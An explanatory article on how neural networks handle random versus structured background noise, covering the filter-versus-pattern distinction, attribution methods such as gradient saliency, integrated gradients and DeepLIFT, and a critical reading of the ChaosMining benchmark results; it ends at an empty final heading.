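# Structured and random noise: how neural networks filter each kind, and what explanation methods make of it

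## Signals, distractors and explanation methods

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. A network that classifies images takes in thousands of numbers, at least one for each pixel, and returns a score for each possible answer. Most of those numbers are usually irrelevant to the answer. A photograph of a dog also captures grass, a fence and the lighting, and a network that recognises dogs has to respond to the dog and ignore the rest. To check that it does, engineers use attribution methods, which score each input feature (a pixel, a sensor reading, an entry in a patient's record) for its importance to a prediction. For an image, the scores form a map that engineers can lay over the picture to see which areas scored highest.

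The content of the rest of the input may affect both how well the network ignores it and how well the map shows this. For example, a photo of a frog, 32 pixels on each side, might sit in the middle of an image 224 pixels on each side, surrounded either by static like that on an untuned television or by a photograph of flowers. The classifier has to name the frog, which takes up about 2% of the image, and ignore everything else. Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) generated images of both kinds in *ChaosMining* to test attribution methods.

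Static has no regularity for a network to learn, because each pixel's value is drawn at random, independently of the others. A flower photograph is far more predictable, since petals form patches of similar colour and outlines continue from pixel to pixel. That might make flowers easier to ignore, because a network can learn what such backgrounds look like. But it might also make them harder to ignore, because the network recognises frogs by edges, colours and textures, which flowers also have. Researchers have reached opposing conclusions, partly because they used the same names for rather different experiments.

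The signal is the part of an input that carries information about the answer, in this case the frog. A distractor is any part that carries none. Random noise, or white noise, is a distractor whose values are independent from one pixel or channel to the next. A channel is one stream of measurements, such as the recording from one microphone. Structured noise is a distractor whose values depend on one another across pixels, time or channels, as in the flowers. Papers differ in how they use these terms. For example, *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses "distractors" for structured noise and "noise" for random noise.

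### The data model

Much of the theory rests on one equation. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, took it over from a study of brain recordings, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

x = a·s + A·n + e

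- x is the input, a list with one number for each pixel or channel.
- s is a single number that stands for the answer, for instance +1 for a frog and −1 for a ship.
- a is the pattern, a list as long as x. It records how far each pixel or channel moves when s goes up by one, and it is zero wherever there is no signal.
- n is a list of the strengths of the structured distractors in this particular input, such as how bright the light was or how loud a hum.
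- A is a table with one column for each of those distractors. The column records how strongly its distractor appears in each pixel or channel.
- e is the random noise, with a fresh and independent value for every pixel or channel.

The entries of a and A stay fixed across a data set, while s, n and e change from one input to the next. The strengths in n average zero and are uncorrelated with s, which makes them distractors. In this model, a column of A can cover the same pixels as a.

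The structure in structured noise comes from A. Suppose the entries of n vary independently, each with variance 1. The distractors then add the sum of Aᵢₖ·Aⱼₖ over all distractors k to the covariance of pixels i and j, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The random term e adds to the variance of each pixel but not to the covariance between different pixels.

Real photographs fit this equation only loosely. The equation adds an object to its background, but a real object usually hides what is behind it. An object that appears in a different place each time also has no single pattern a. The equation is still useful because it allows exact answers for linear models, the simplest kind of network. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its list of weights, w, is the filter it uses to recover the answer from the data, whereas the pattern a describes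 how the answer appears in the data. The best filter depends on A as well as on a.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses noise that is structured in space. Clark and colleagues smoothed white noise on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, so that each pixel became a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that fall off over about 10 pixels. Neighbouring pixels are then averages of nearly the same values. Away from the edges of the image, this smoothing gives two pixels 10 apart a correlation of about 0.78, compared with zero in white noise. They then mixed this background with a small geometric shape in the proportions 1 − α and α, so α sets the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal relative to the distractors.

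The channel example comes from the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues. Two sensors record from a person's head. The first picks up a brain signal s and the heartbeat d, so x₁ = s + d. The second picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. In the notation above, a is (1, 0), the single column of A is (1, 1), and e is zero. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives s exactly. The same subtraction works for two microphones that pick up the same mains hum, if only one also picks up a speaker.

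### Where the distractor lies, and what a model can do with it

Subtraction works in the heartbeat example because the distractor reaches both sensors. This is an overlapping distractor, which covers the signal's pixels or channels and extends beyond them, so pixels elsewhere reveal part of what is covering the signal. A separate distractor occupies pixels or channels that hold no signal, and it is independent of whatever lies in the signal's pixels. A printed page on a desk can have both. A shadow across the page and the desk is overlapping, and the brightness of the bare desk helps a reader judge how dark the shadow on the page is. The grain of the wood is separate, so looking at it doesn't help the reader make out the print.

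Clark and colleagues used overlapping distractors, with smoothed backgrounds that continue underneath the shape. The distractor is separate in the frog among flowers, where Shi and colleagues replaced a square of the background with the object and left no flower inside the square. Their sound recordings similarly have ten channels, with a spoken command in the first and either static or rainforest animal calls in the other nine. White noise can also overlap the signal, as in one XAI-TRIS condition, but pixels elsewhere cannot be used to infer that noise.

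An overlapping distractor turns some features into suppressors. A suppressor is a feature that has no statistical link to the answer but still improves predictions, because it helps to subtract noise from another feature. The second sensor above is a suppressor, since it predicts s no better than chance on its own but makes the prediction perfect when combined with the first. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so age acts as a suppressor: a model predicts the disease better if it uses the patient's age to compare the reading with the right norm. In photographs, the general lighting can play this role, since a model can use the brightness of the background to correct the brightness of the object.

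A confound is a different thing. It is a feature that has a statistical link to the answer in the training data without being a cause or effect of it. The usual example is a watermark. If one picture agency supplied most of the horses in a training set and stamped its name on every photograph, the stamp predicts "horse" in that set, and a model that relies on it will do badly on pictures without the stamp. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, draw the contrast with arrows. In their diagram of a suppressor, the answer and the suppressor both act on a third feature and have no connection with each other. In their diagram of a confounder, one variable acts on both the answer and another feature. (They use the word, as statisticians often do, for the common cause behind a misleading link. In the horse example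 that would be the agency, and the stamp would be the trace it leaves.)

An engineer who finds a confound will want to remove it, but removing a suppressor only makes the model worse. Wilming and colleagues point out that attribution methods do not distinguish between the two and can give either a high score. A false-positive attribution is importance that a method assigns to a feature with no statistical link to the answer, so any score for a pure suppressor counts as one. Not everyone agrees that such a score is a mistake when the model uses the feature.

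### Attribution methods

Gradient saliency is the oldest of the explanation methods in common use. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) measured each pixel's importance by the absolute size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Some papers instead use "salience" to mean high brightness or sharp contrast in an image, regardless of what a model has learned. "Visual prominence" is a safer term for that.

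A derivative describes only how a function behaves very close to the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this with a function of one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives the feature no importance, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. To define the absence of a feature, many methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of signal and to which the model gives a score near zero. The usual choice is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of pure noise would also represent the absence of an object, though a black image may give cleaner pictures of edges.

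Integrated gradients, the method that they propose, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way. For feature i and a network F the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′). In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the feature gets a score of 1.

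DeepLIFT reaches the same total with less computation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) defines the method, which compares every unit's activity with its activity on the baseline and passes the differences back to the input in a single sweep. Feature ablation is a cruder method that replaces a pixel or patch with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used an early version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering parts of an image to see which mattered to the classifier.

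Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP distributes the output score backward through the network, one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the shares in every layer add up to the same total. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) proved that for a common class of networks, the basic form of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value.

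LIME and SHAP don't need access to the network's internals. LIME blanks out groups of features in many combinations, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of cost sharing. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. For example, if the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), each feature gets ½. Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to the first feature, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for images, since 10,000 pixels have 10,000! orders, so SHAP approximates them. One popular version also fits a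 local linear model, and Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) group it with LIME for that reason in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*.

### Noise in the input and noise in the map

Attribution maps often look speckled, with bright dots scattered over areas of no interest. Many papers call this noise too, but it is a property of the map, and even a clean photograph can produce it. Some of it comes from training. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of a network from different random starting weights and found that the variation between their gradient maps of the same image was about 70% larger than the average map.

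The noise in an explanation map need not increase with the noise in the input. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) added increasing amounts of random noise to images of handwritten digits. The gradient maps had considerable speckle, which stayed about the same as the input got noisier. The maps from basic LRP were crisp on clean digits and deteriorated as the noise grew, as expected, since the method multiplies by the pixel values and so copies their noise into the map. The comparison was by eye and used a small network.

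False-positive attribution and visual noise are measured differently. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested for both in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They added up the importance assigned to a random patch that was irrelevant to the task, and separately computed the map's total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring scores. Only the first test is relevant to false-positive attribution. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a measure of the second kind, which runs a small filter over the map to detect abrupt changes between pixels and estimates a noise variance from the result. The calculation uses neither the input nor the correct answer, so a smooth map that highlights the flowers in a picture of a frog, but misses the frog, could still get an excellent score.

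## How a trained model removes each kind of noise

A linear model can reduce noise by averaging over many pixels, so that chance errors partly cancel, or by subtracting one pixel from another that contains the same noise. Only averaging works on random noise, because the noise in one pixel holds no information about the noise in any other. With structured noise, the model can also use subtraction, which can sometimes remove the noise completely.

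### Averaging and subtraction

Suppose a signal appears with equal strength in all 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 patch, and each pixel has independent random noise with a variance of 1. If a model gives every pixel a weight of 1/1,024, the signal keeps its full strength, while the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1/32 of its value in a single pixel. Halving that would take four times as many pixels. The noise never reaches zero, because random noise of variance σ² in each pixel adds σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the variance of the output, where w₁, w₂, … are the pixel weights. Since the weights are squared, subtracting one noisy pixel from another adds as much random noise as summing them.

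In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans and colleagues illustrate subtraction with a toy case of the same form as the heartbeat recording, x = (s + d, d), where s lies between −1 and 1 and d is a randomly varying distractor. The weights must meet two conditions, which Kindermans and colleagues set out in 2016 for the general data model. The product w·a must equal 1, so the signal keeps its true size, and w must be perpendicular to every column of A, so the distractors contribute nothing. In the toy case, the signal's direction is (1, 0) and the distractor's is (1, 1). Only the weights (1, −1) meet both conditions, and they cancel the distractor exactly, however strong it is.

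If the distractor's direction changes, the direction of the weights must change too. If d appeared twice as strongly in the second feature, the weights would be (1, −0.5), and if it appeared there with the opposite sign, they would be (1, 1). A filter that suits one kind of noise can therefore be wrong for another. Changing the signal's direction has less effect. If half of the signal also appeared in the second feature, making its direction (1, 0.5), the right weights would be (2, −2), which point the same way as before. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. The effect is strongest with two features, because only one direction is perpendicular to the distractor. With thousands of pixels and a few distractors, many sets of weights meet the conditions.

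Random noise then determines which of them is best. Its contribution to the output grows with the sum of the squared weights, so the model should use the smallest weights that still meet the conditions, which usually means spreading them over many pixels. If there are no structured distractors, the smallest weights with w·a = 1 point along the signal's direction.

### The best filter

When random noise is present too, cancelling a distractor completely is no longer the best choice. The best compromise between reducing the two kinds of noise depends on Σ, a table of the noise covariances between all pairs of pixels. If the distractor strengths are independent with variance 1, as before, and every pixel has random noise of variance σ², then Σ = AAᵀ + σ²I, where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

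Suppose two equally common classes lie at +a and −a, and the model decides between them by the sign of w·x. The signal shifts this output by w·a in one direction or the other, and the noise gives it a variance of w·Σw. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability of a correct answer is

Φ(w·a / √(w·Σw))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(1), for example, is about 0.84. The fraction is largest where its derivative with respect to w is zero. That happens when Σw is proportional to a, so the best filter is

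w ∝ Σ⁻¹a

With w = Σ⁻¹a, both w·a and w·Σw equal a·Σ⁻¹a, so the accuracy is Φ(√(a·Σ⁻¹a)). Wilming and colleagues use the same filter because it is Bayes optimal here, meaning that no classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors.

The table applies the formula to two features, each with a noise variance of 1, and a signal of length 1.

| Signal direction a | Noise correlation | Best weights (up to scale) | a·Σ⁻¹a | Accuracy |
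|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 84% |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | (1, −0.8) | 2.78 | 95% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 0.56 | 77% |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.8 | (1, −1) | 5 | 99% |

When only feature 1 holds the signal and the noise in the two features is independent, feature 2 is useless. A noise correlation of 0.8 makes feature 2 a suppressor and raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. Such a correlation arises, for example, if a shared distractor accounts for 0.8 of the noise variance in each feature and random noise for the other 0.2. The weights (1, −0.8) cut the distractor's contribution from 0.8 to 0.032. They increase the random noise's contribution from 0.2 to 0.328, because they add random noise from feature 2, but the total noise variance still falls from 1 to 0.36. Subtracting all of feature 2 would remove the distractor entirely but leave slightly more noise variance, 0.4.

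The same correlation does harm if the signal moves both features in the same direction, lowering accuracy to 77% from the 84% reached with the same signal in independent noise. The distractor also tends to raise or lower both features together, so it looks like the signal, and subtracting one feature from the other would remove both. The model can only add the features, and the noise has a variance of 1.8 in that direction. If the signal moves the features in opposite directions, subtraction combines the signal from both features while canceling most of the noise, and accuracy reaches 99%. Structured noise is therefore easy to remove when its direction differs from the signal's.

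Neuroscientists have studied the unfavourable case at length, since brain cells also share noise. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes how cells in the cortex inherit both signal and noise from the smaller population of cells that provides their input. Averaging over more cortical cells can't remove this noise. In the notation above, if every feature holds a signal of strength 1 and the noise of every pair of features has a correlation of 0.8, accuracy never rises above about 87%, however many features the model uses. With independent noise, nine features would give 99.9%. In a model of the retina, *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* found that the noise mostly varied along the directions that best distinguished one stimulus from another. Making the noise independent, by shuffling the responses between trials, made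 the stimuli easier to tell apart.

### Separate distractors

The pixels of a separate distractor are no use for subtraction. To see what this does to the filter, split the input into the signal's pixels, with noise covariance Σ₁, and the remaining pixels, with covariance Σ₂. Because the distractor is independent of everything in the signal's pixels, the covariances between the two groups are all zero, and Σ⁻¹ consists of Σ₁⁻¹ and Σ₂⁻¹ with zeros elsewhere. The signal is also zero outside its own pixels, so a = (a₁, 0) and

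w ∝ Σ⁻¹a = (Σ₁⁻¹a₁, 0)

Σ₂ has dropped out, so the best possible accuracy is the same whether the separate distractor is static or a photograph of flowers. In both cases, the best weight for every distractor pixel is zero. The distractor type doesn't matter for non-linear models either, because if the border of an image is independent of both the answer and the contents of the middle, seeing the border doesn't change the probability of any answer.

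If the frog always sits in the middle of the image, an ideal classifier would therefore do equally well with either background. Training only approximates this ideal. If it leaves small weights v on the border, they add v·Σ₂v to the variance of the output, an amount that depends on how the border pixels vary together. One background may well be easier than the other in practice, but the cause would have to be the training or the design of the network, since there is no noise on the frog that the network could use the border to subtract.

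### Filters and patterns

A good filter can look quite unlike the pattern of the signal that it extracts, and Haufe and colleagues built their 2013 paper around this difference. They showed how to work out a pattern for a trained model, as the direction in which the input varies when the model's output varies. For a linear model with output y = w·x, it is

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

The pattern's entry for each feature is that feature's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. Haufe and colleagues proved that each filter has exactly one such pattern if the rest of the data is uncorrelated with the output.

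The output of the filter (1, −0.8) from the table has a covariance of 1.36 with feature 1 and 0 with feature 2, and a variance of 1.36. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly shows that only feature 1 holds the signal. Gradient saliency, which for a linear model is the size of the weights, would instead give feature 2 a score of 0.8. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the noise is random and equally strong everywhere, and also in the 77% case, where the noise lies along the signal.

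A feature without any signal can even get the largest weight. In one example from the 2013 paper, the second of two channels holds no information about the class. Its noise is much weaker than the noise in the first channel, and the two have a correlation of about −0.77. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), because the model has to magnify the second channel for its noise to offset the noise in the first. This filter's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

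Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The distractor made up 60% of the data, the signal 10% and further noise the rest. Over 100 simulated data sets, the filters of ordinary logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. They had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 with one type of penalty and 0.76 with another, which penalized squared weights. The squared penalty acts much like extra random noise, so it moves the filter closer to the pattern. The patterns computed from the same filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

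Nobody knows the true pattern in real brain recordings, but estimates can be partly checked against physics, because electrical activity from one small brain region spreads over the scalp smoothly and predictably. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from a resting person's recordings and looked for the single brain source that best explained each one. The patterns matched the predicted spread with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and the filters with only 0.27 to 0.56.

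### Evidence from deep networks

A deep network isn't linear, but subtraction can still be its best strategy. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three features, x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), where d is the distractor and the answer depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. No linear classifier solves this task. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where each bracket uses the third feature to remove the distractor. The gradient of this product varies with the input but is always perpendicular to the distractor's direction, (1, −1, 1), as the weights of a linear filter must be to cancel it.

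An ideal classifier would do this, but a trained network may not. In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues examined VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 dense layers, which others had trained on ImageNet photographs. Each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, y = w·x, so they could treat it as a linear model and compare its weights with its pattern.

For this they needed a measure of how well a given direction u captures the signal in a neuron's input. They estimated the signal as S = u·y/(w·u), subtracted it from the input, and searched the remainder for the weighted sum, with weights v, that correlated best with the neuron's output. The quality measure is

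ρ = 1 − max over v of corr(y, v·(x − S))

The score ρ equals 1 if no weighted sum of the remainder's features correlates with y, and 0 if some weighted sum still reproduces y perfectly. In the toy case x = (s + d, d), where s and d each have variance 1, removing the signal along the pattern (1, 0) leaves (d, d), which is uncorrelated with s, so ρ = 1. Using the direction of the weights, (1, −1), instead leaves d + s/2 in both features, which has a correlation of 0.45 with s, so ρ is 0.55.

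The team fitted the patterns on half of the training images and v on the other half, and computed ρ on the 50,000 validation images. Random directions, the baseline, captured almost nothing. The directions of the weights captured part of the signal in the first layer, but in the higher layers they did little better than random directions. The learned patterns did much better throughout the network. In the dense layers, the best results came from fitting two patterns per neuron, one for positive and one for negative values of y. (The paper goes on to build two explanation methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, on these patterns.)

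Kindermans and colleagues took the result as a sign that the noise VGG-16's neurons must filter out is mostly structured distractors. The result is good evidence that a deep network's weights are a poor guide to the signals its neurons detect. The success of the learned patterns is partly to be expected, because their formula comes from setting the covariance between y and the remainder to zero, and ρ measures almost the same thing. The results on validation images show only that the patterns also hold for new photographs.

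The evidence that the network had learned to subtract noise is weaker. A neuron's pattern is proportional to the covariance of its inputs multiplied by its weights, so if the inputs are correlated, the pattern will generally differ from the weights, even if the weights are random. Correlated inputs make subtraction possible, but they don't show that training tuned the weights to do it. Repeating the test with each neuron's weights shuffled would help to show whether it did. The test also defines signal and distractor relative to a single neuron. For a neuron that responds to fur, a wheel is a distractor, even in a photograph of a car. High values of ρ are therefore weak evidence of how the whole network handles an image's background.

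Later studies have found the same difference between filters and patterns inside other networks, though with filters that the researchers fitted themselves. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) studied concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activity that stand for a concept such as "band-aid". Researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it, and use its weights, which are a filter, as the direction. To find the true direction, Pahde and colleagues added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and compared each image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on three data sets, patterns were closer than filters to the true direction. The filters were better at separating the two groups of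 images, as the theory predicts. Rescaling the activity of the neurons before fitting brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, extended the data model to many concepts at once and gave each concept a filter and a pattern. They use the filter to find where in an image a concept is present, and the pattern to test how the network's prediction changes when there is more or less of that concept. Their method looks for both directions without labels, and on synthetic data it recovered the true pairs. It assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, so its results can't independently confirm this. Real networks have no true pairs to compare with, so Doumanoglou and colleagues relied on other checks, such as how well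 the filters picked out objects that people had labelled.

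## The case that structured noise is easier for networks and for explanations

The main evidence that structured noise is easier, both for networks and for the methods that explain them, is *ChaosMining*, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues. An ideal classifier would recognise an object equally well against a photograph and against static, but most of the networks they trained classified small objects more accurately against a photograph. The attribution methods usually located the object better with photographic backgrounds too, and Shi and colleagues called this pattern surprising.

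### The experiment

The objects came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. The static was Gaussian noise, and the flower photographs came from a collection covering 102 kinds of flower. For each type of background, one set of images had the object always in the centre and another had it at a new random position in each image. Each of the four sets had 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. The validation images used objects and flower photographs that were not in the training images, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising particular backgrounds.

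The paper describes these images as having a low signal-to-noise ratio because few of their features are predictive, even though the object itself is not faint.

The sound experiments used one-second recordings in ten channels. The first channel held a command, one of 35 words such as "left" or "stop", and the other nine held static or animal calls. Each kind of noise had about 85,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples.

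Shi and colleagues trained eight image networks: six convolutional networks and two vision transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and learns to combine information between them. The four sound networks were a plain recurrent network (RNN), which reads a recording step by step; an LSTM, a recurrent network that retains information for longer; a temporal convolutional network; and a transformer. They trained every network for 30 passes through its data and repeated the experiments five times with different random seeds.

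The abstract describes all the networks as trained from scratch, but one line in the appendix calls the image networks "pre-trained". A network that had already learned from ordinary photographs would have had an advantage in learning to classify flowers. The results fit training from scratch better. AlexNet and VGG13, two older convolutional networks, never rose above chance in any of the four conditions, which would be surprising if they could already recognise objects. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' lack of skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers and make deep networks easier to train.

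### How they scored the explanations

Shi and colleagues tested gradient saliency, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and feature ablation. The last three used an input of all zeros as the baseline. For ablation, they divided the image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and replaced one patch at a time. One patch coincides exactly with an object in the centre, which helps ablation with both kinds of background.

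To score a map, they first blurred it with a Gaussian filter that had a standard deviation of 6 pixels. They took the 1,024 highest-scoring pixels, as many as the object has, and found the smallest rectangle that contained all of them. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that this rectangle shares with the object's true square divided by the total area that the two cover:

IoU = area(rectangle ∩ object) / area(rectangle ∪ object)

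A perfect match gets 1, and a rectangle around the entire image gets 0.02. A rectangle of the right size that is half its width too far to the left gets ⅓.

In practice, even an excellent map scores below 1. Suppose a method gives every pixel of the object the same importance and every other pixel none. Blurring this map rounds off the square's corners, so some of the top 1,024 pixels lie just beyond its sides. The rectangle grows to 34 by 34 pixels, and the score is 1,024/1,156, or about 0.89.

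The score measures only whether the map points to the right place, not whether the network used the frog's legs or its eyes. If the object is always in the centre, a map that highlighted the centre of every image would also score well, whatever the network had learned.

For sound, Shi and colleagues used a simpler score, the share of total absolute importance assigned to the channel containing the spoken command. A method that spread importance evenly across the channels would score 0.1.

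### Results for images

The clearest results come from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with skip connections. The table compares the two backgrounds when the object is in the centre.

| ResNet-50, object in the centre | Static | Flowers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 87.7% | +4.5 points |
| Overlap, gradient saliency | 0.66 | 0.76 | +0.10 |
| Overlap, DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.64 | +0.31 |
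| Overlap, integrated gradients | 0.46 | 0.68 | +0.22 |
| Overlap, feature ablation | 0.68 | 0.86 | +0.18 |

The network made about 27% fewer errors with flowers than with static. The choice of 10,000 validation images would typically shift the difference in accuracy by only about half a point, too little to explain the gap. The explanations improved even more. With static, DeepLIFT's typical score was the same as that of a box of the right size placed off target by half its width. With flowers, its score was equivalent to placing the box about 7 pixels off target, and Ablation came close to the 0.89 that a uniform map of the object would get.

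Gradient saliency gained the least, but it had less to gain than DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. Shi and colleagues recommend it as the best method overall because it usually scored highest and it needed the least computation. One of the exceptions was ResNet-50 with a centred object, where ablation did better, especially with flowers.

The paper's summary, that networks filter out structured noise better than random noise, leaves out several contrary results. Both vision transformers lost accuracy when flowers replaced static around randomly positioned objects. With objects at random positions, the overlap for gradient saliency also fell slightly for several convolutional networks. Even with the object in the centre, the overlap for ablation on one transformer, ViT-L/32, fell from 0.709 with static to 0.542 with flowers.

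Position may matter so much to transformers because of how they divide up an image. ViT-L/32 uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a centred object fills exactly one patch and every other patch is pure background. An object at a random position usually straddles four patches, each of which also contains background. ViT-B/16 uses patches a quarter of that area, and at least one of them always lies entirely inside the object. Shi and colleagues found that ViT-L/32 did better than ViT-B/16 on centred objects but worse on objects at random positions, and they suggest that the mixing of object and background within patches is the likely reason. They did not test whether this mixing also makes flowers harder than static, but it could, because a patch that is half frog and half petal contains two sets of edges and colours.

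Convolutional networks also did better when the object stayed in the centre, even though their filters should in theory respond to an object the same way wherever it is. The evidence that flowers help is therefore strongest for convolutional networks with objects in a fixed position.

### Results for sound

Shi and colleagues report the same general pattern for sound, with networks and attribution methods both doing better when the nine irrelevant channels held animal calls rather than static. The plain RNN, however, did worse with animal calls. The temporal convolutional network was much more accurate than the other three networks. Integrated gradients was the weakest attribution method for every network. Shi and colleagues suspect the cause is the all-zero baseline, or the straight path from it to the input, which passes through recordings unlike any real sound.

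The sound experiment is in one way a purer test than the image experiment, because the command is always in the first channel. Any difference between the two kinds of noise must therefore come from weights on the other nine channels that training did not remove. Shi and colleagues also prepared recordings with the command in a random channel, but no network learned to classify them, so the comparison covers only the easier task.

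### Why structure might help

Shi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for their results, but they ran no experiments to check either. The first is that networks encode and recognise structured data more easily. The second, which concerns only ablation, is that a patch of a photograph has some coherent meaning, so removing a whole patch at a time suits structured backgrounds.

Their results count against the second explanation. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients assign importance pixel by pixel, without patches, yet both improved more than ablation did on ResNet-50. Ablation also got much worse with flowers on ViT-L/32, which should have been the ideal case for ablation by patches because Shi and colleagues removed the same patches that the network uses.

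The first explanation is vague, but there is a plausible way to make it precise for convolutional networks. Their early filters often detect edges, and the simplest edge detector subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. If both pixels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a variance of

2(1 − ρ)

For static, ρ is zero and the variance is 2. In the smooth parts of a photograph, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so ρ is close to 1. If ρ is 0.95, the variance is 0.1, a twentieth of the variance for static of the same overall strength. The network gets this reduction from filters it already needs to recognise frogs and ships.

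Weak responses to the background are especially useful to a network like ResNet-50. Its last convolutional layer divides a 224-by-224 image into a 7-by-7 grid, and the network averages over all 49 positions before classifying the image. A centred object takes up roughly one position, and the other 48 contain mostly background. ResNet-50 cannot simply learn to disregard the border, because the average gives every position the same weight. It has to learn filters that respond strongly to objects and weakly elsewhere, and static would make this harder if it activated edge detectors everywhere.

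An obvious weakness of this argument is that flowers have edges too. Petals and leaves could activate the same filters as a frog, while static has no shapes that resemble an animal. Measuring how strongly each layer responds to the two backgrounds would show which effect is larger. Another test would be to scramble the flower photographs so that they stayed smooth but no longer contained recognisable flowers. If networks did just as well with these, smoothness would be the likely cause.

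The explanations might have improved simply because the networks did, since a network that ignores the background better should also have a cleaner map. Shi and colleagues found a similar link in a third set of experiments, which used tables of numbers instead of images. They wrote 15 formulas, each with one to ten inputs, and trained small networks to predict each formula's result from those inputs mixed with irrelevant random ones, usually 100. They varied the number of irrelevant inputs, the amount of training data and the design of the network, and found that the attribution methods generally identified the right inputs more reliably when the network predicted better. All the irrelevant inputs were random noise, so these experiments don't directly compare random noise with structured noise.

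Better predictions probably don't account for the whole improvement. On ResNet-50, the same 4.5-point rise in accuracy came with a gain of 0.10 for gradient saliency and 0.31 for DeepLIFT. Both methods were applied to the same networks, so some of the difference must come from the methods. This may be because DeepLIFT and integrated gradients take account of how far each pixel is from the baseline, while gradient saliency uses only the slope. Static varies widely from pixel to pixel, and some of that variation can end up in the map, as it did in the LRP maps of noisy digits. This wouldn't explain the gain for ablation.

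The experiments with formulas also show that the best method depends on what the scores are for. Gradient saliency was the most reliable at ranking relevant inputs above irrelevant ones. But when Shi and colleagues compared the scores with the correct values, which they calculated from the formulas, integrated gradients was the most accurate and saliency the least.

They then used attribution methods to discard features from a bank's data on customer satisfaction, which had 369 features and 6,016 customers after they balanced the two classes. They trained a network, removed the least important half of the features, and repeated this until three were left. Choosing features with ablation, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT consistently led to better predictions than following the same procedure with traditional statistical models. Gradient saliency, which did best in most of the synthetic tests,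 was not among these consistently better methods. It's hard to say why, because real customer records differ from the synthetic formulas in many ways.

### Limits and later evidence

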